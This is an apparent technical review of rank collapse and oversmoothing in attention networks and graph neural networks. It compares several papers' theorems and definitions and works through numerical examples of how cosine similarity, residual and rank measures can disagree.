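| 2 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.00081 | 0.00046 |
| 4 | 0.0000018 | 0.0000000005 |

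The measured value is 0.66 times the cube of the previous depth's value at depth 2, and 1.75 times at depth 3, so a cubic rule with a coefficient near one fits well. An exact match would be surprising, because the measured values are residuals divided by the size of the token matrix, while the theorem concerns the undivided residual.

At depth 4, the rule predicts a value around 10⁻⁹, but the measured value is more than a thousand times larger. The measured value barely changes between depths 4 and 12, probably because rounding hides differences as small as those the rule predicts.

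The same paper also shows why it matters that each layer computes its scores afresh. Its modified attention mixes each layer's scores with those of earlier layers. The older scores can differ between rows even when the current tokens are nearly equal, so the upper bound gains a term proportional to r, which is much larger than r³ when r is small. The modified network's relative residual was still 0.397 at depth 12, but that figure probably overstates the effect of mixing scores. The relative residual was already 0.880 with one layer, when there were no earlier scores to mix in. The network's setting of 0.5 also appears to pass on half of each layer's input directly, much like a skip connection.

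Dong and colleagues tested three larger language models from 2018 and 2019, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. They ran each on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies, before and after training, and plotted the relative residual at every layer. Without skip connections, the tokens in all three models quickly became almost identical, and keeping the MLPs made little difference. They warn against concluding that MLPs don't help, because removing the skip connections gives the MLPs inputs very unlike those in training. They expect the tokens to converge more slowly if the models are retrained.

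A similar caution applies to the trained attention-only versions. BERT's attention weights were trained with skip connections in place, and the attention-only network was never trained itself. The result shows what those attention layers do on their own, not that BERT's tokens collapse in normal use. The untrained versions, which don't have this mismatch, also collapsed.

Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard later ran similar tests on a text classifier trained on news articles and on Vision Transformers trained on handwritten digits and on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained the complete models first, then removed components. Without skip connections, the relative residual fell sharply from the first layers, with both softmax and their alternative normalisation. They leave training attention-only networks from scratch to future work.

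In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues did train a network without skip connections or MLPs. They trained a single attention layer to predict the next positions of two points moving along opposite arcs of a circle, then applied it repeatedly to its own output. With 32 hidden dimensions, the two predicted points drifted together instead of following their arcs, but with 128 the drift was hardly visible. They link this to the larger β of wider layers. But a larger β only loosens the upper bound, so the theorem allows slower convergence in wider layers but doesn't imply it.

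### Causal and sparse masks

The argument so far requires every token to attend to every other. With three tokens, equal scores and a causal mask, the rows of attention weights are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). These rows stay different no matter how similar the tokens become, so a small E no longer makes the rows of P nearly equal. Wu and colleagues point out that this is why the proof by Dong and colleagues can't cover masks.

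The doubly exponential rate also fails in this case. With two tokens under a causal mask and a value matrix that leaves vectors unchanged, the first token stays where it is. As the second token approaches the first, its attention scores for the two tokens become equal, so its weight on the first approaches one half. The difference between the tokens then roughly halves with each layer, which is only exponential convergence.

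Wu and colleagues prove that convergence still happens under a wide range of masks. They treat a mask as a directed graph, with an arrow from token j to token i if i may attend to j. A path of arrows from j to i means that j can influence i over several layers; *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* calls j a "direct or indirect context" for i. A token with a path to every other token is a centre node. The radius of the graph, written ρ here, is the number of steps from a centre node to the token furthest from it, using the best-placed centre node if there are several. For 128 tokens:

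| Mask | Centre nodes | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | all tokens | 1 |
| Causal | the first token | 1 |
| Window: itself and one neighbour on each side | all tokens | 64 |
| One-way window: itself and the token before | the first token | 127 |

The theorem requires at least one centre node. It also assumes that every token may attend to itself, that the query and key matrices stay within a fixed bound, and that the product of the value matrices does too, however many layers it covers. Under these assumptions, there is a smallest weight ε > 0 that every permitted connection receives in every layer, and

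μ(X_t) ≤ C (1 − ε^ρ)^(t/ρ)

where X_t is the token matrix after t layers, μ is the Frobenius norm of the residual, and C doesn't depend on t.

The preprint by Wu and colleagues sets out the full proof. Its assumptions on the weight matrices keep the tokens, and therefore the scores, bounded, so the attention weights can't be arbitrarily close to zero. If we set the value matrices aside, each layer only averages the tokens' values for a given feature, which can't raise the largest value or lower the smallest. Suppose the centre node's value lies a fraction p of the way down from the largest to the smallest. Each token gives a weight of at least ε to every token it attends to, so after ρ layers the centre node's original value has a weight of at least ε^ρ in every token. Every token's value is then at least pε^ρ of the original gap below the old maximum and at least (1 − p)ε^ρ of it above the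 old minimum. The new gap is therefore at most 1 − ε^ρ times the original.

The guarantee is very weak for long sequences. Under a causal mask on 128 tokens, the last token divides its weight among all 128, so ε is at most 1/128 and the theorem guarantees a reduction of less than 1% per layer. But with equal weights and unchanged value vectors, the residual eventually halves in each layer. For the two-sided window, ε is at most 1/3 and the radius is 64, so the guaranteed reduction over 64 layers is at most 3⁻⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

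Wu and colleagues infer from the formula that local attention, with its larger radius, should slow the collapse. A weaker upper bound alone doesn't establish this, but there is a more direct reason. With a window of one neighbour on each side, a token's vector after 12 layers depends only on tokens up to 12 positions away. Two tokens more than 24 positions apart therefore have no inputs in common, so attention has not yet made their vectors more similar. The restriction also means that information needs more layers to travel between distant tokens.

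Their experiments support the inference. They ran attention-only versions of BERT on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens under the four masks in the table, with both random and trained weights. The residual fell towards zero under every mask, but more slowly under the local ones. They also varied the divisor applied to the scores. A smaller divisor concentrates the weights more, which slowed the initial collapse, as in the two-token example with s = 2. This slowing was stronger with full attention than with local masks, and stronger in early layers than in later ones.

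### How the two theorems fit together

| | Dong and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | none | any with self-attention and a centre node |
| Heads | one or more | one |
| Weight matrices | ‖W_QK‖_1 ‖W_h‖_1,∞ ≤ β for every head and layer | bounded queries and keys; bounded product of value matrices |
| Initial residual | below 1/√a | any size |
| Guaranteed rate | doubly exponential | exponential |
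| Measure | composite size | Frobenius norm |

For a single-head network without a mask whose weights satisfy both sets of assumptions, the theorem of Wu and colleagues guarantees that the residual eventually becomes small, whatever its initial size. Once it is small enough, the cubic rate applies. In the two-token example that starts at s = 2, the residual declines slowly for a long time, then collapses suddenly. Under a causal mask, only the exponential guarantee applies.

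Both theorems bound the undivided residual, which would also go to zero if the tokens themselves shrank to zero. If the value matrices are invertible and their smallest singular values stay above a fixed positive number, each layer can shrink the shared part of the tokens only by a limited factor. The cubic rate makes the residual shrink doubly exponentially, which is faster than the shared part can shrink. The relative residual therefore goes to zero as well, unless the shared part is zero or nearly so, as with the tokens 1 and −1 in the previous section.

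In both theorems, Dong and colleagues prove that the residual goes to zero, so the tokens approach one another in length as well as direction. This is more specific than convergence to a rank-one matrix, which is how they describe the result.

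## Identical, proportional and aligned tokens

The rows of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of one vector, but they need not be identical. Such a matrix has the form X = avᵀ, where v is the shared vector and a is a column with one number per token. If all the numbers in a are equal, the tokens are identical. If they differ, the tokens are only proportional. Some may be longer than others, and two tokens whose numbers have opposite signs point in opposite directions. Tokens can also be aligned, with a high cosine similarity between every pair, while the matrix has a rank above one.

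| Condition | Tokens | Rank | Cosine similarities | Relative residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0) | 1 | all 1 | 0 |
| Proportional, one sign | (3, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) | 1 | all 1 | 0.378 |
| Proportional, opposite signs | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Aligned | (10, 1), (10, −1) | 2 | 0.980 | 0.0995 |
| Two groups | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | 2 | 1 within a group, 0 between groups, mean 1/3 | 0.707 |

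The relative residuals use the Frobenius norm. For the tokens (3, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the mean is (2, 0), the residual has norm √2 and the whole matrix has norm √14, so the relative residual is √2/√14 ≈ 0.378.

The tokens in the first three rows of the table have rank 1, but only those in the first two have cosine similarities of 1. Only the relative residual identifies identical tokens, by being exactly zero. The aligned tokens have rank 2 but are much closer to identical than the three proportional tokens, which have rank 1.

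For a rank-one matrix, the relative residual depends only on the entries of a. Its square is 1 − (mean of a)²/(mean of a²). One token much longer than the others is enough to make the residual large. For example, if four tokens point in the same direction and have lengths 100, 1, 1 and 1, every cosine is 1 but the relative residual is 0.857.

### Later layers can still separate proportional tokens

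Later layers normally can't separate identical tokens, as the first section explained, but they can use the differences in length between proportional tokens. For example, the tokens (3, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) form a matrix of rank 1. An MLP could keep each token's first feature and set the second to max(0, first feature − 2), which gives (3, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0), a matrix of rank 2.

Attention also treats the two conditions differently. The score between proportional tokens i and j is a_i a_j times a constant, so tokens of different lengths can have different attention weights. A single head keeps the tokens proportional because it only averages the numbers in a, but two heads together may not keep them proportional. For example, if the tokens are (3, 0) and (1, 0), a head with equal weights gives both an average of 2 in the first feature. Another head might give the first token weights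 of 0.75 and 0.25 and the second token weights of 0.59 and 0.41, for averages of 2.5 and 2.18. If the output matrix writes the two heads' results to separate features, the new tokens are (2, 2.5) and (2, 2.18), and the rank rises to 2.

### Three definitions of oversmoothing

Dovonon and colleagues give three definitions of oversmoothing that correspond to these conditions. Each describes the limit as the number of layers goes to infinity and must hold for every input.

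| Definition | Quantity | Limit | Tokens in the limit, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input convergence | High-to-low frequency ratio | 0 | identical |
| Angle convergence | Mean cosine similarity | 1 | proportional, one sign |
| Rank collapse | Effective rank | 1 | proportional, any signs |

To compute the effective rank, they divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, so that the results add up to one like probabilities. They then take the entropy of these numbers and raise e to that power. A matrix with one nonzero singular value has an effective rank of 1, and a matrix with k equal singular values has an effective rank of k. (The printed formula has one minus sign too many and would give the reciprocal, which has the same limit of 1.)

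They call the definitions "progressively relaxed", meaning that each implies the next. Input convergence implies angle convergence because each token is the mean token plus its own row of the residual. If r is the ratio in the first definition and n is the number of tokens, that row is at most √n × r times as long as the mean token, so the angle between each token and the mean token goes to zero as r does. For 128 tokens, a ratio of 0.01 guarantees that each token lies within 6.5 degrees of the mean token, so every pair of tokens has a cosine of at least 0.974.

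Suppose every token lies within a small angle θ of the first token. Projecting each token onto the first token's direction gives a rank-one matrix, and each projection differs from the original token by at most sin θ times that token's length. The root sum of squares of the singular values of X after the first is therefore at most sin θ times ‖X‖_F. As θ goes to zero, these singular values become negligible relative to the first, and the effective rank goes to 1.

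This step requires the mean cosine to converge to 1. Every pair's cosine must then converge to 1 as well, because no cosine can exceed 1 to offset a low one. At a finite depth, a mean close to 1 doesn't rule out an outlying token, and neither does a small relative residual. If 127 tokens are identical and one is orthogonal to all of them, the mean cosine is still 0.984.

The converse implications are false. A network whose tokens always have the proportions 3, 1 and 2 satisfies angle convergence, but its relative residual stays at 0.378. A network whose two tokens converge to the proportions 1 and −1 satisfies rank collapse, but their cosine converges to −1.

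The chain would also break if the third definition used exact rank. In the first section's example of repeated averaging, the ranks converged to 2, although the limiting matrix had rank 1. Effective rank avoids this problem because it changes continuously as a singular value approaches zero.

### A rank-one limit with opposite tokens

Dovonon and colleagues prove that a simplified Transformer can reach the third condition without the first two. Their layer has a skip connection but no MLP or normalisation, and every layer uses the same attention matrix P and the same weights W (the value matrix times the output matrix):

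X becomes X + P X W

If p is an eigenvalue of P and h is an eigenvalue of W, the layer multiplies the corresponding part of X by 1 + hp. After many layers, the part with the largest multiplier dominates. The eigenvalue 1 of P belongs to the pattern in which all tokens are equal, and the other eigenvalues belong to differences between tokens. If all the eigenvalues of W lie between −1 and 0, the layer shrinks the equal-token pattern the most, so a pattern of differences dominates.

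For example, suppose each of two tokens attends to itself with weight 0.75 and to the other with weight 0.25, and W multiplies every vector by −0.9. The layer then subtracts 0.9 times each token's weighted average from that token. This multiplies the mean of the two tokens by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and their difference by 1 − 0.9 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.55.

| Layers | First token | Second token | Cosine similarity |
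|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
| 1 | (0.425, −0.125) | (−0.125, 0.425) | −0.541 |
| 2 | (0.166, −0.136) | (−0.136, 0.166) | −0.981 |
| 3 | (0.085, −0.082) | (−0.082, 0.085) | −0.999 |

The effective rank and the relative residual both go to 1 as the tokens come to point in opposite directions. Someone who measured only the rank would call this collapse, while someone who measured only cosines would describe the tokens as moving apart.

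If several parts tie for the largest multiplier, the matrix can keep a rank above one. Without the skip connection, the multiplier is hp instead of 1 + hp, the pattern of equal tokens always dominates, and all three definitions hold. This agrees with the theorems for attention-only networks. However, Dovonon and colleagues list the theorem of Dong and colleagues under rank collapse in their review of earlier theory. Under their own definitions, it would be input convergence, since the residual goes to zero.

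### Looser descriptions of the same theorem

Other papers describe the theorem only in terms of direction. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki write in a footnote that the tokens "become perfectly proportional vectors". They repeat this in an appendix and add that every pair then has cosine similarity 1. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, summarises the result as convergence to "a single direction".

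Masumura and Taki's formula for rank collapse is stricter than their description, because it requires the norm of the residual to approach zero. The tokens (3, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) are proportional, but their residual has norm √2. The remark about cosines also needs a condition on signs, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are proportional but have a cosine of −1. Neither slip affects the proofs, which use the residual. But the difference between identical and proportional tokens matters when comparing the proofs with the paper's plots of cosine similarity, because the cosine is 1 both for identical tokens and for proportional tokens of the same sign.

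Noci and colleagues had already pointed out the difference in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, where they describe the limit in the theorem as "a slightly stronger notion of a rank-1 matrix", since the tokens must have the same length as well as the same direction. Later in the paper, they write that the covariance matrix of the tokens is zero whenever X has rank one, but that is true only for identical tokens. The tokens (3, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) form a rank-one matrix, yet their first feature has a variance of 2/3. The paper's theorem on vanishing gradients is unaffected because it separately assumes identical rows.

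The correlation that Noci and colleagues use to follow the tokens is also slightly different from a cosine. It is the expected dot product of two tokens over random initial weights, divided by the square root of the product of their expected squared lengths. They state that it equals 1 if and only if the tokens are perfectly aligned. A correlation of 1 does imply perfect alignment, but perfectly aligned tokens can also have a lower correlation. Suppose two tokens always point the same way, with lengths 1 and 2 in half of the random draws and 2 and 1 in the other half. Their cosine is always 1, but their expected dot product is 2 and both expected squared lengths are 2.5, so the correlation is 0.8.

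Trochelmann and colleagues average this correlation over all pairs of tokens, call the result "token alignment", and treat a value near 1 as rank collapse. Wang and colleagues, who also study post-norm models, reserve "exact collapse" for a matrix whose rows are all identical. The two papers, published in the same year, therefore define collapse differently, although layer normalisation brings the two conditions close together in practice.

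### Groups of tokens and partial rank collapse

Masumura and Taki contrast the theorem with their finding that in trained models many tokens, but not all, have a cosine similarity of about 1 with one another. They call this "partial rank collapse" and define it as a matrix degenerating to a lower rank that is still above one. The last row of the opening table is a small example, with two directions, each shared by two tokens.

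If every token belongs to one of k groups, and the tokens in each group are multiples of one vector, the rank is at most k. To see this, write the token matrix as a sum with one term per group:

X = a_1 v_1ᵀ + … + a_k v_kᵀ

Here v_g is the direction of group g, and a_g has nonzero entries only for the tokens in that group. Each term has rank one, so the rank of the sum is at most the number of groups. It can be lower. For example, three groups with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give a rank of 2, because the third direction is the sum of the other two. Two groups with opposite directions have a combined rank of 1, even though the cosine between them is −1.

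Each token outside the groups raises this limit by one. If 100 of 128 tokens share a direction and the other 28 are unrestricted, the rank can be as high as 29. 61% of pairs then have a cosine of 1, which would appear as a prominent peak in a plot of the cosines.

A large group of tokens that share a direction doesn't always reduce the rank, either. The paper's smaller GPT-2 model has 1,024 tokens with 768 features each, so its token matrix has rank at most 768. A single such group forces the rank below 768 only if it contains at least 258 tokens. The larger GPT-2 model has 1,024 features per token, so even two proportional tokens rule out full rank.

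These limits apply only to exact proportionality. Tokens with a pairwise cosine of 0.98 can have full rank, as the aligned tokens in the opening table do. A peak near 1 in a plot of cosines is good evidence that groups of aligned tokens exist, but it doesn't show that the cosines are exactly 1. Showing that the rank has fallen requires the singular values.

The mean cosine can be the same whether or not the vectors form groups. It is 1/3 for the two groups in the table and also for four vectors whose pairwise cosines are all 1/3, although the first matrix has rank 2 and the second has rank 4. Masumura and Taki plot the full distribution of cosines, which distinguishes the two cases because the groups produce values of 0 and 1, while the other four vectors produce only 1/3.

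### Tokens on a line

*Force without transmission* (2026) uses "rank collapse" for another condition. It subtracts the mean token and computes the stable rank of what remains, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is 1 when the tokens' deviations from the mean are all multiples of one vector, which means the tokens lie on a straight line that need not pass through the origin.

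A value of 1 means that the deviations all lie along one direction. The paper describes the tokens this way too, but they need not point in one direction. For example, the tokens (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) lie on a line and give a value of 1, although the first and last are at a right angle to each other. The measure is undefined for identical tokens, because their deviations are all zero and the formula becomes 0/0. In the opening table, it is 1 for the last four rows and undefined for the first.

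Those small examples exaggerate the problem, since two different tokens always lie on a line. With hundreds of tokens, a stable rank near 1 after centring is a real restriction. It means that the tokens differ from one another almost entirely along one direction, though the differences can be any size. Proportional tokens always meet this condition unless they are identical, but tokens can meet it without being proportional.

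### Before and after layer normalisation

Layer normalisation turns proportional tokens of one sign into identical tokens. Take a token av, where a is positive. Subtracting the mean of its features leaves a times the centred version of v. The standard deviation is also a times that of v, so dividing by it cancels a. The learned gain and offset are the same for every token and therefore don't reintroduce a difference. (The argument fails if all the features of v are equal, since the standard deviation is then zero.)

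With three features, layer normalization maps the tokens (3, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) all to (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) before the gain and offset. Their relative residual falls from 0.378 to 0. Proportional tokens with opposite signs become two opposite vectors, and adding a learned offset can raise the rank from 1 to 2.

In practice the cancellation is not quite exact, because implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Very short tokens therefore stay shorter than the rest. For example, with a constant of 0.00001, the first feature of the token (0.001, 0, 0) becomes 0.21 instead of 1.41.

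Whether researchers find proportional or identical tokens can thus depend on where in a block they measure. In a pre-norm model, the skip connection carries X itself, while the attention step and the MLP receive LN(X). Suppose X contains the three proportional tokens above. Every row of LN(X) is the same, so the attention step returns one vector for all tokens, say (0, 1, 0). Adding it to X gives (3, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0). The first two have a cosine of 0.894, and the matrix has rank 2. The tokens were identical at the input of the attention step, but they differ after the next normalisation because the skip connection preserved their different lengths.

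A post-norm model normalises the sum of each sublayer's input and output, which makes tokens that are positive multiples of one another identical. Later layers receive only the normalised tokens, so the tokens remain identical.

Once all tokens have the same length, high cosine similarity and a small relative residual are the same condition. If c is the mean cosine similarity over pairs of different tokens, then

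relative residual = √( (1 − 1/n)(1 − c) )

For 128 tokens of equal length, a mean cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a relative residual of 0.0996. This correspondence may be why Trochelmann and colleagues find that token alignment and other measures of rank collapse, including that of Dong and colleagues, behave similarly in practice. Trochelmann and colleagues use post-norm models, which reset the token lengths at every step, but they measure the tokens just after the skip connection's addition, where the lengths may differ a little. A learned gain and offset can also make the lengths unequal, so the formula is exact only without them.

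Cirrincione's theorem on layer normalisation does not apply to proportional tokens of one sign, although it appears to rule out any merging of proportional tokens. Under the theorem's four conditions, layer normalisation preserves the affine rank, which is the rank of the matrix after subtracting one of the tokens from every row. The affine rank is 0 for identical tokens and 1 for different tokens on a line. The fourth condition excludes cases in which the tokens' standard deviations are a linear combination of the columns of the matrix after each token is centred. Proportional tokens of one sign are such a case. For the three tokens above, the standard deviations and every column are multiples of (3, 1, 2).

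Cirrincione considers the exception rare and states that the fourth condition always holds when there are more tokens than features. But adding the token (4, 0, 0) gives four tokens with three features, and normalisation still makes all four identical.

The theorem also fails in the other direction. The tokens (2, −2, 0), (2, −1, −1) and (2, 0, −2) lie on a line and meet all four conditions. Normalisation gives them equal lengths, which moves them onto a circle. Three different points on a circle can't lie on a line, so the affine rank rises from 1 to 2. The theorem's claim about ordinary rank holds when the offset is zero, because rescaling rows by nonzero numbers can't change how many are independent. For proportional tokens, that rank is 1 before and after normalisation, so it doesn't reflect their change into identical tokens.

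### Over-smoothing as a special case of rank collapse

The difference between identical and proportional vectors also matters for graph neural networks, where it led to conflicting accounts of oversmoothing. Roth (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs*, defines rank collapse and oversmoothing so that one contains the other. Roth puts the node vectors in the rows of a matrix X and divides it by its Frobenius norm after each layer. Rank collapse means that the distance between this rescaled matrix and some rank-one matrix goes to zero with depth. The rank-one matrix may change from layer to layer.

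Over-smoothing is the case in which the rank-one matrices have one of two forms:

1uᵀ or D^(1/2) 1uᵀ

Here u is any vector, and D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, where a node's degree is its number of neighbours. In the first form, all nodes have the same vector. In the second, each node's vector is u multiplied by the square root of the node's degree.

Both forms come from how the network mixes neighbours. Each layer multiplies every column of X by the same mixing matrix, so after many layers each column is close to a multiple of that matrix's dominant eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If all the columns are multiples of one vector, X has rank one and its rows are also multiples of a single vector. When each node takes a plain average of its neighbours, the dominant eigenvector has equal entries. A common alternative divides the weight of each link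 by the square roots of the degrees at both ends, and the entries of its dominant eigenvector are the square roots of the degrees. Roth proves that in networks without nonlinear functions, learned weights almost never prevent this convergence towards rank one, even if they differ between layers.

Suppose one node is linked to eight others, which are also linked to one another in four pairs. The central node has degree 8 and the rest have degree 2, so the second form makes the central node's vector twice as long as the others. All cosines between node vectors are 1, but the relative residual stays at 0.272 however deep the network becomes. The vectors are proportional with the same sign, and this is over-smoothing under Roth's definition.

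Some earlier studies had reported convergence to equal vectors, while others had proved that the same networks converge to the degree-weighted form. Unless every node has the same degree, only a zero matrix can have both forms. Roth attributes the conflict to the scale problem discussed earlier, in which small weights shrank all the vectors towards zero, and treats this shrinking as a separate problem.

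The definitions of Roth and of Dovonon and colleagues divide the possible rank-one limits at different points:

| Limit after rescaling | Dovonon and colleagues | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | input convergence, angle convergence and rank collapse | over-smoothing and rank collapse |
| Lengths proportional to √degree | angle convergence and rank collapse | over-smoothing and rank collapse |
| Other lengths, one sign | angle convergence and rank collapse | rank collapse |
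| Opposite signs | rank collapse | rank collapse |

Only the first of Roth's two forms is relevant to attention, because attention weights sum to one for each token. Roth proves convergence to this form for single-head attention, even when the weights change from layer to layer, and notes that the argument doesn't extend to several heads.

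## Why cosine similarity and rank measures can disagree

Roth and Dovonon et al. both define collapse in the limit of infinite depth. Real networks have only a few dozen layers, and their tokens still differ at the last one, so researchers need to measure how similar the tokens have become. For the same token matrix, a cosine measure can indicate near-total collapse while a rank measure indicates almost none, or the other way round.

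### What each measure calculates and ignores

The mean cosine similarity of tokens x_1, …, x_n is

c = average over all pairs i ≠ j of x_i·x_j / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖)

It ignores the lengths of the tokens, and a single average can hide groups.

The correlation that Noci and colleagues use in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* takes averages over random initial weights, written E, before dividing:

ρ_ij = E[x_i·x_j] / √( E‖x_i‖² E‖x_j‖² )

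The correlation was below the cosine in an earlier example, but it can also be above it, because it gives more weight to draws in which the tokens are long. Suppose two tokens both have length 10 and point in the same direction in half of the draws, and both have length 1 and are perpendicular in the other half. Their cosine averages 0.5, but their correlation is 50/50.5, or about 0.99. Trochelmann and colleagues apply the formula to trained models by replacing the expectations with values from the network. For a single token matrix, no averaging is involved, so ρ is the ordinary cosine.

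Rank measures start from the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … of the token matrix:

exact rank = number of singular values above a threshold

effective rank = exp( −Σ p_k log p_k )

stable rank = (σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1²

The effective rank has two versions. The one described earlier, introduced by Roy and Vetterli in 2007, sets p_k to σ_k divided by the sum of the singular values. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides σ_k² by the sum of the squares and reports the entropy without taking the exponential. Squaring gives the largest singular value more weight. For singular values of 3 and 1, the effective rank is 1.75 using the values and 1.38 using their squares, and the stable rank is 1.11.

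Exact rank doesn't depend on how large a singular value is once it passes the threshold. Stable rank depends only on the largest value's share of the total, so it is the same whether the rest lies in one direction or in hundreds. Effective rank depends on every singular value.

None of the three rank measures depends on which tokens contribute to a direction. Four tokens equal to (1, 0) have singular values 2 and 0. One token equal to (2, 0) and three equal to (0, 0) have the same singular values, but their relative residual is 0.87 instead of zero. In general, multiplying X from the left by any rotation mixes the tokens but leaves the singular values unchanged.

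### When cosine and residual agree

The formula given earlier, which links the mean cosine to the relative residual for tokens of equal length, takes only a few steps to derive. Let every token have length ℓ, and let m be the mean token. The squared length of a sum of vectors is the sum of all their dot products, including each vector's product with itself, so

n²‖m‖² = nℓ² + n(n − 1)cℓ²

Noci and colleagues call the left side C(X) and calculate how it grows from layer to layer. The squared Frobenius norm of the residual is ‖X‖_F² − n‖m‖², and ‖X‖_F² is nℓ². Dividing one by the other gives

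(relative residual)² = 1 − ‖m‖²/ℓ² = (1 − 1/n)(1 − c)

If the token lengths differ, the same steps work with c replaced by the average dot product of two different tokens divided by the average squared length of a token. This ratio gives long tokens more weight than the mean cosine does. When all tokens have the same expected squared length, the average of Noci's correlation over all pairs equals this ratio with expectations in the numerator and denominator. The correlation is then closer to the residual than to the cosine.

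This formula probably explains why Trochelmann and colleagues find that token alignment and Dong's measure behave similarly. Their method, KiteNorm, makes token lengths more nearly equal than ordinary layer normalisation does. It learns a single gain and offset shared by all features, instead of a separate pair for each feature, so every token leaves the normalisation with almost the same length. In a network of L layers, it also multiplies the output of each attention step or MLP by 1/(2L), so adding that output changes the lengths little unless it was very large before scaling. The two measures still agree only approximately, because Dong's composite size is not the Frobenius norm.

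The same algebra applies to two measures that *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) presents as complementary. One is the mean cosine of 10,000 random pairs of code samples. The other is the "mean-norm ratio", the length of the mean vector divided by the average vector length. If all n vectors have equal length and their mean pairwise cosine is c, the square of this ratio is 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c. With thousands of samples, the ratio is then close to √c, so it adds information only to the extent that lengths vary.

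### An example with 768 tokens

Suppose there are 768 tokens with 768 features each. Each token is the sum of a common vector u of length 3 and its own noise vector, which has independent Gaussian entries and an expected squared length of 1.

| Measure | Original tokens | After subtracting the mean token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.90 | about 0 |
| Relative residual | 0.32 | 1 |
| Exact rank | 768 | 767 |
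| Effective rank, from singular values | 425 | 618 |
| Effective rank, from their squares | 2.6 | 465 |
| Stable rank | 1.1 | about 190 |

In 768 dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to u and to one another. Two tokens therefore have a dot product of about 3² = 9, and each has a squared length of about 9 + 1 = 10. Their cosine is about 9/10 = 0.9. By the formula above, the relative residual is √(767/768 × 0.1), or about 0.32.

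The exact rank is 768 because continuous random noise vectors are linearly independent with probability one. In practice, the measured rank depends on the threshold, because the singular values of the noise spread between 0 and 2. A threshold of 0.1 gives a rank of about 719, a threshold of 1 gives about 300, and any threshold well above 2 gives 1.

The effective ranks depend on the singular values. The common vector produces one singular value of about 3√768, or 83. The other 767 come from the noise and average 0.85, so they add up to about 651. The largest value therefore accounts for 11% of the sum of the singular values, but 90% of the sum of their squares (about 6,914 out of 7,680).

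Let p be this share, h the entropy of the two-way split between p and 1 − p, and r the effective rank of the remaining values by themselves. The properties of entropy then give

effective rank = e^h × r^(1 − p)

With singular values, p is 0.113 and r is 618, which gives 1.42 × 618^0.887 = 425. With squared singular values, p is 0.90 and r is 465, which gives 1.38 × 465^0.10 = 2.6. The stable rank is 7,680/6,914, or 1.1.

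Subtracting the mean token removes the singular value of 83 and leaves the noise. The effective rank is then 618 rather than 767 because the singular values of noise are unequal. The Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory predicts how their squares are distributed. *EigenTrack* (2025) uses this law as a noise baseline for the internal vectors of language models.

Any two of the original tokens are about √2 apart, the same distance as without u. A researcher who reported only the mean cosine, the stable rank or the effective rank computed from squared singular values would still have reason to call these tokens collapsed, but one who reported the exact rank or the effective rank computed from the singular values themselves would not.

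### A shared mean direction in real models

Researchers call vectors anisotropic when they spread unevenly across directions. The vectors may share a large mean, as in the example, or they may vary around their mean more in some directions than in others. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) measures both. It measures how evenly the variance is distributed over the dimensions with IsoScore, from Rudman and colleagues (2022). Adding the same vector to every token doesn't change the IsoScore, but adding u to pure noise raises the mean cosine from about 0 to 0.9.

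*The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) provides evidence of a large shared mean in current models. In layer 27 of the language model Qwen3-0.6B, one singular value dominates, and the mean vector aligns more closely with its singular direction than with any other. The largest singular value in the 768-token example also comes from the mean.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compare 21 language models on parallel sentences in ten languages. For each layer they pool 10,000 tokens per language and calculate the mean cosine of 5,000 random pairs. They also subtract the mean and count how many principal components (the directions of greatest variance) are needed to reach 98% of the variance. Four of the models show how far the two numbers can diverge:

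| Model | Features | Mean cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same mean cosine, but OPT-6.7B needs more than 1,700 times as many components. It resembles the 768-token example, which would need about 545 components. Its tokens share a large mean and differ from it in thousands of directions. Because the pairs come from many sentences, these cosines show that tokens are similar across texts. They don't isolate similarity within one sequence, which the theorems about attention describe.

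Even the models with two components keep differences between tokens. (Two is the lowest number the procedure allows, so one direction might be enough.) Holmström and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify which of ten languages the vectors at each layer came from. Using all features, the classifiers were at least 96% accurate at every layer of every model. In the middle layers of Qwen3, classifiers that used only the two main components did no better than chance, while those that used only the remaining directions, which hold the last 2% of the variance, were 96–99% accurate. Language is a coarse property, so the test doesn't establish that finer differences between tokens survive equally well.

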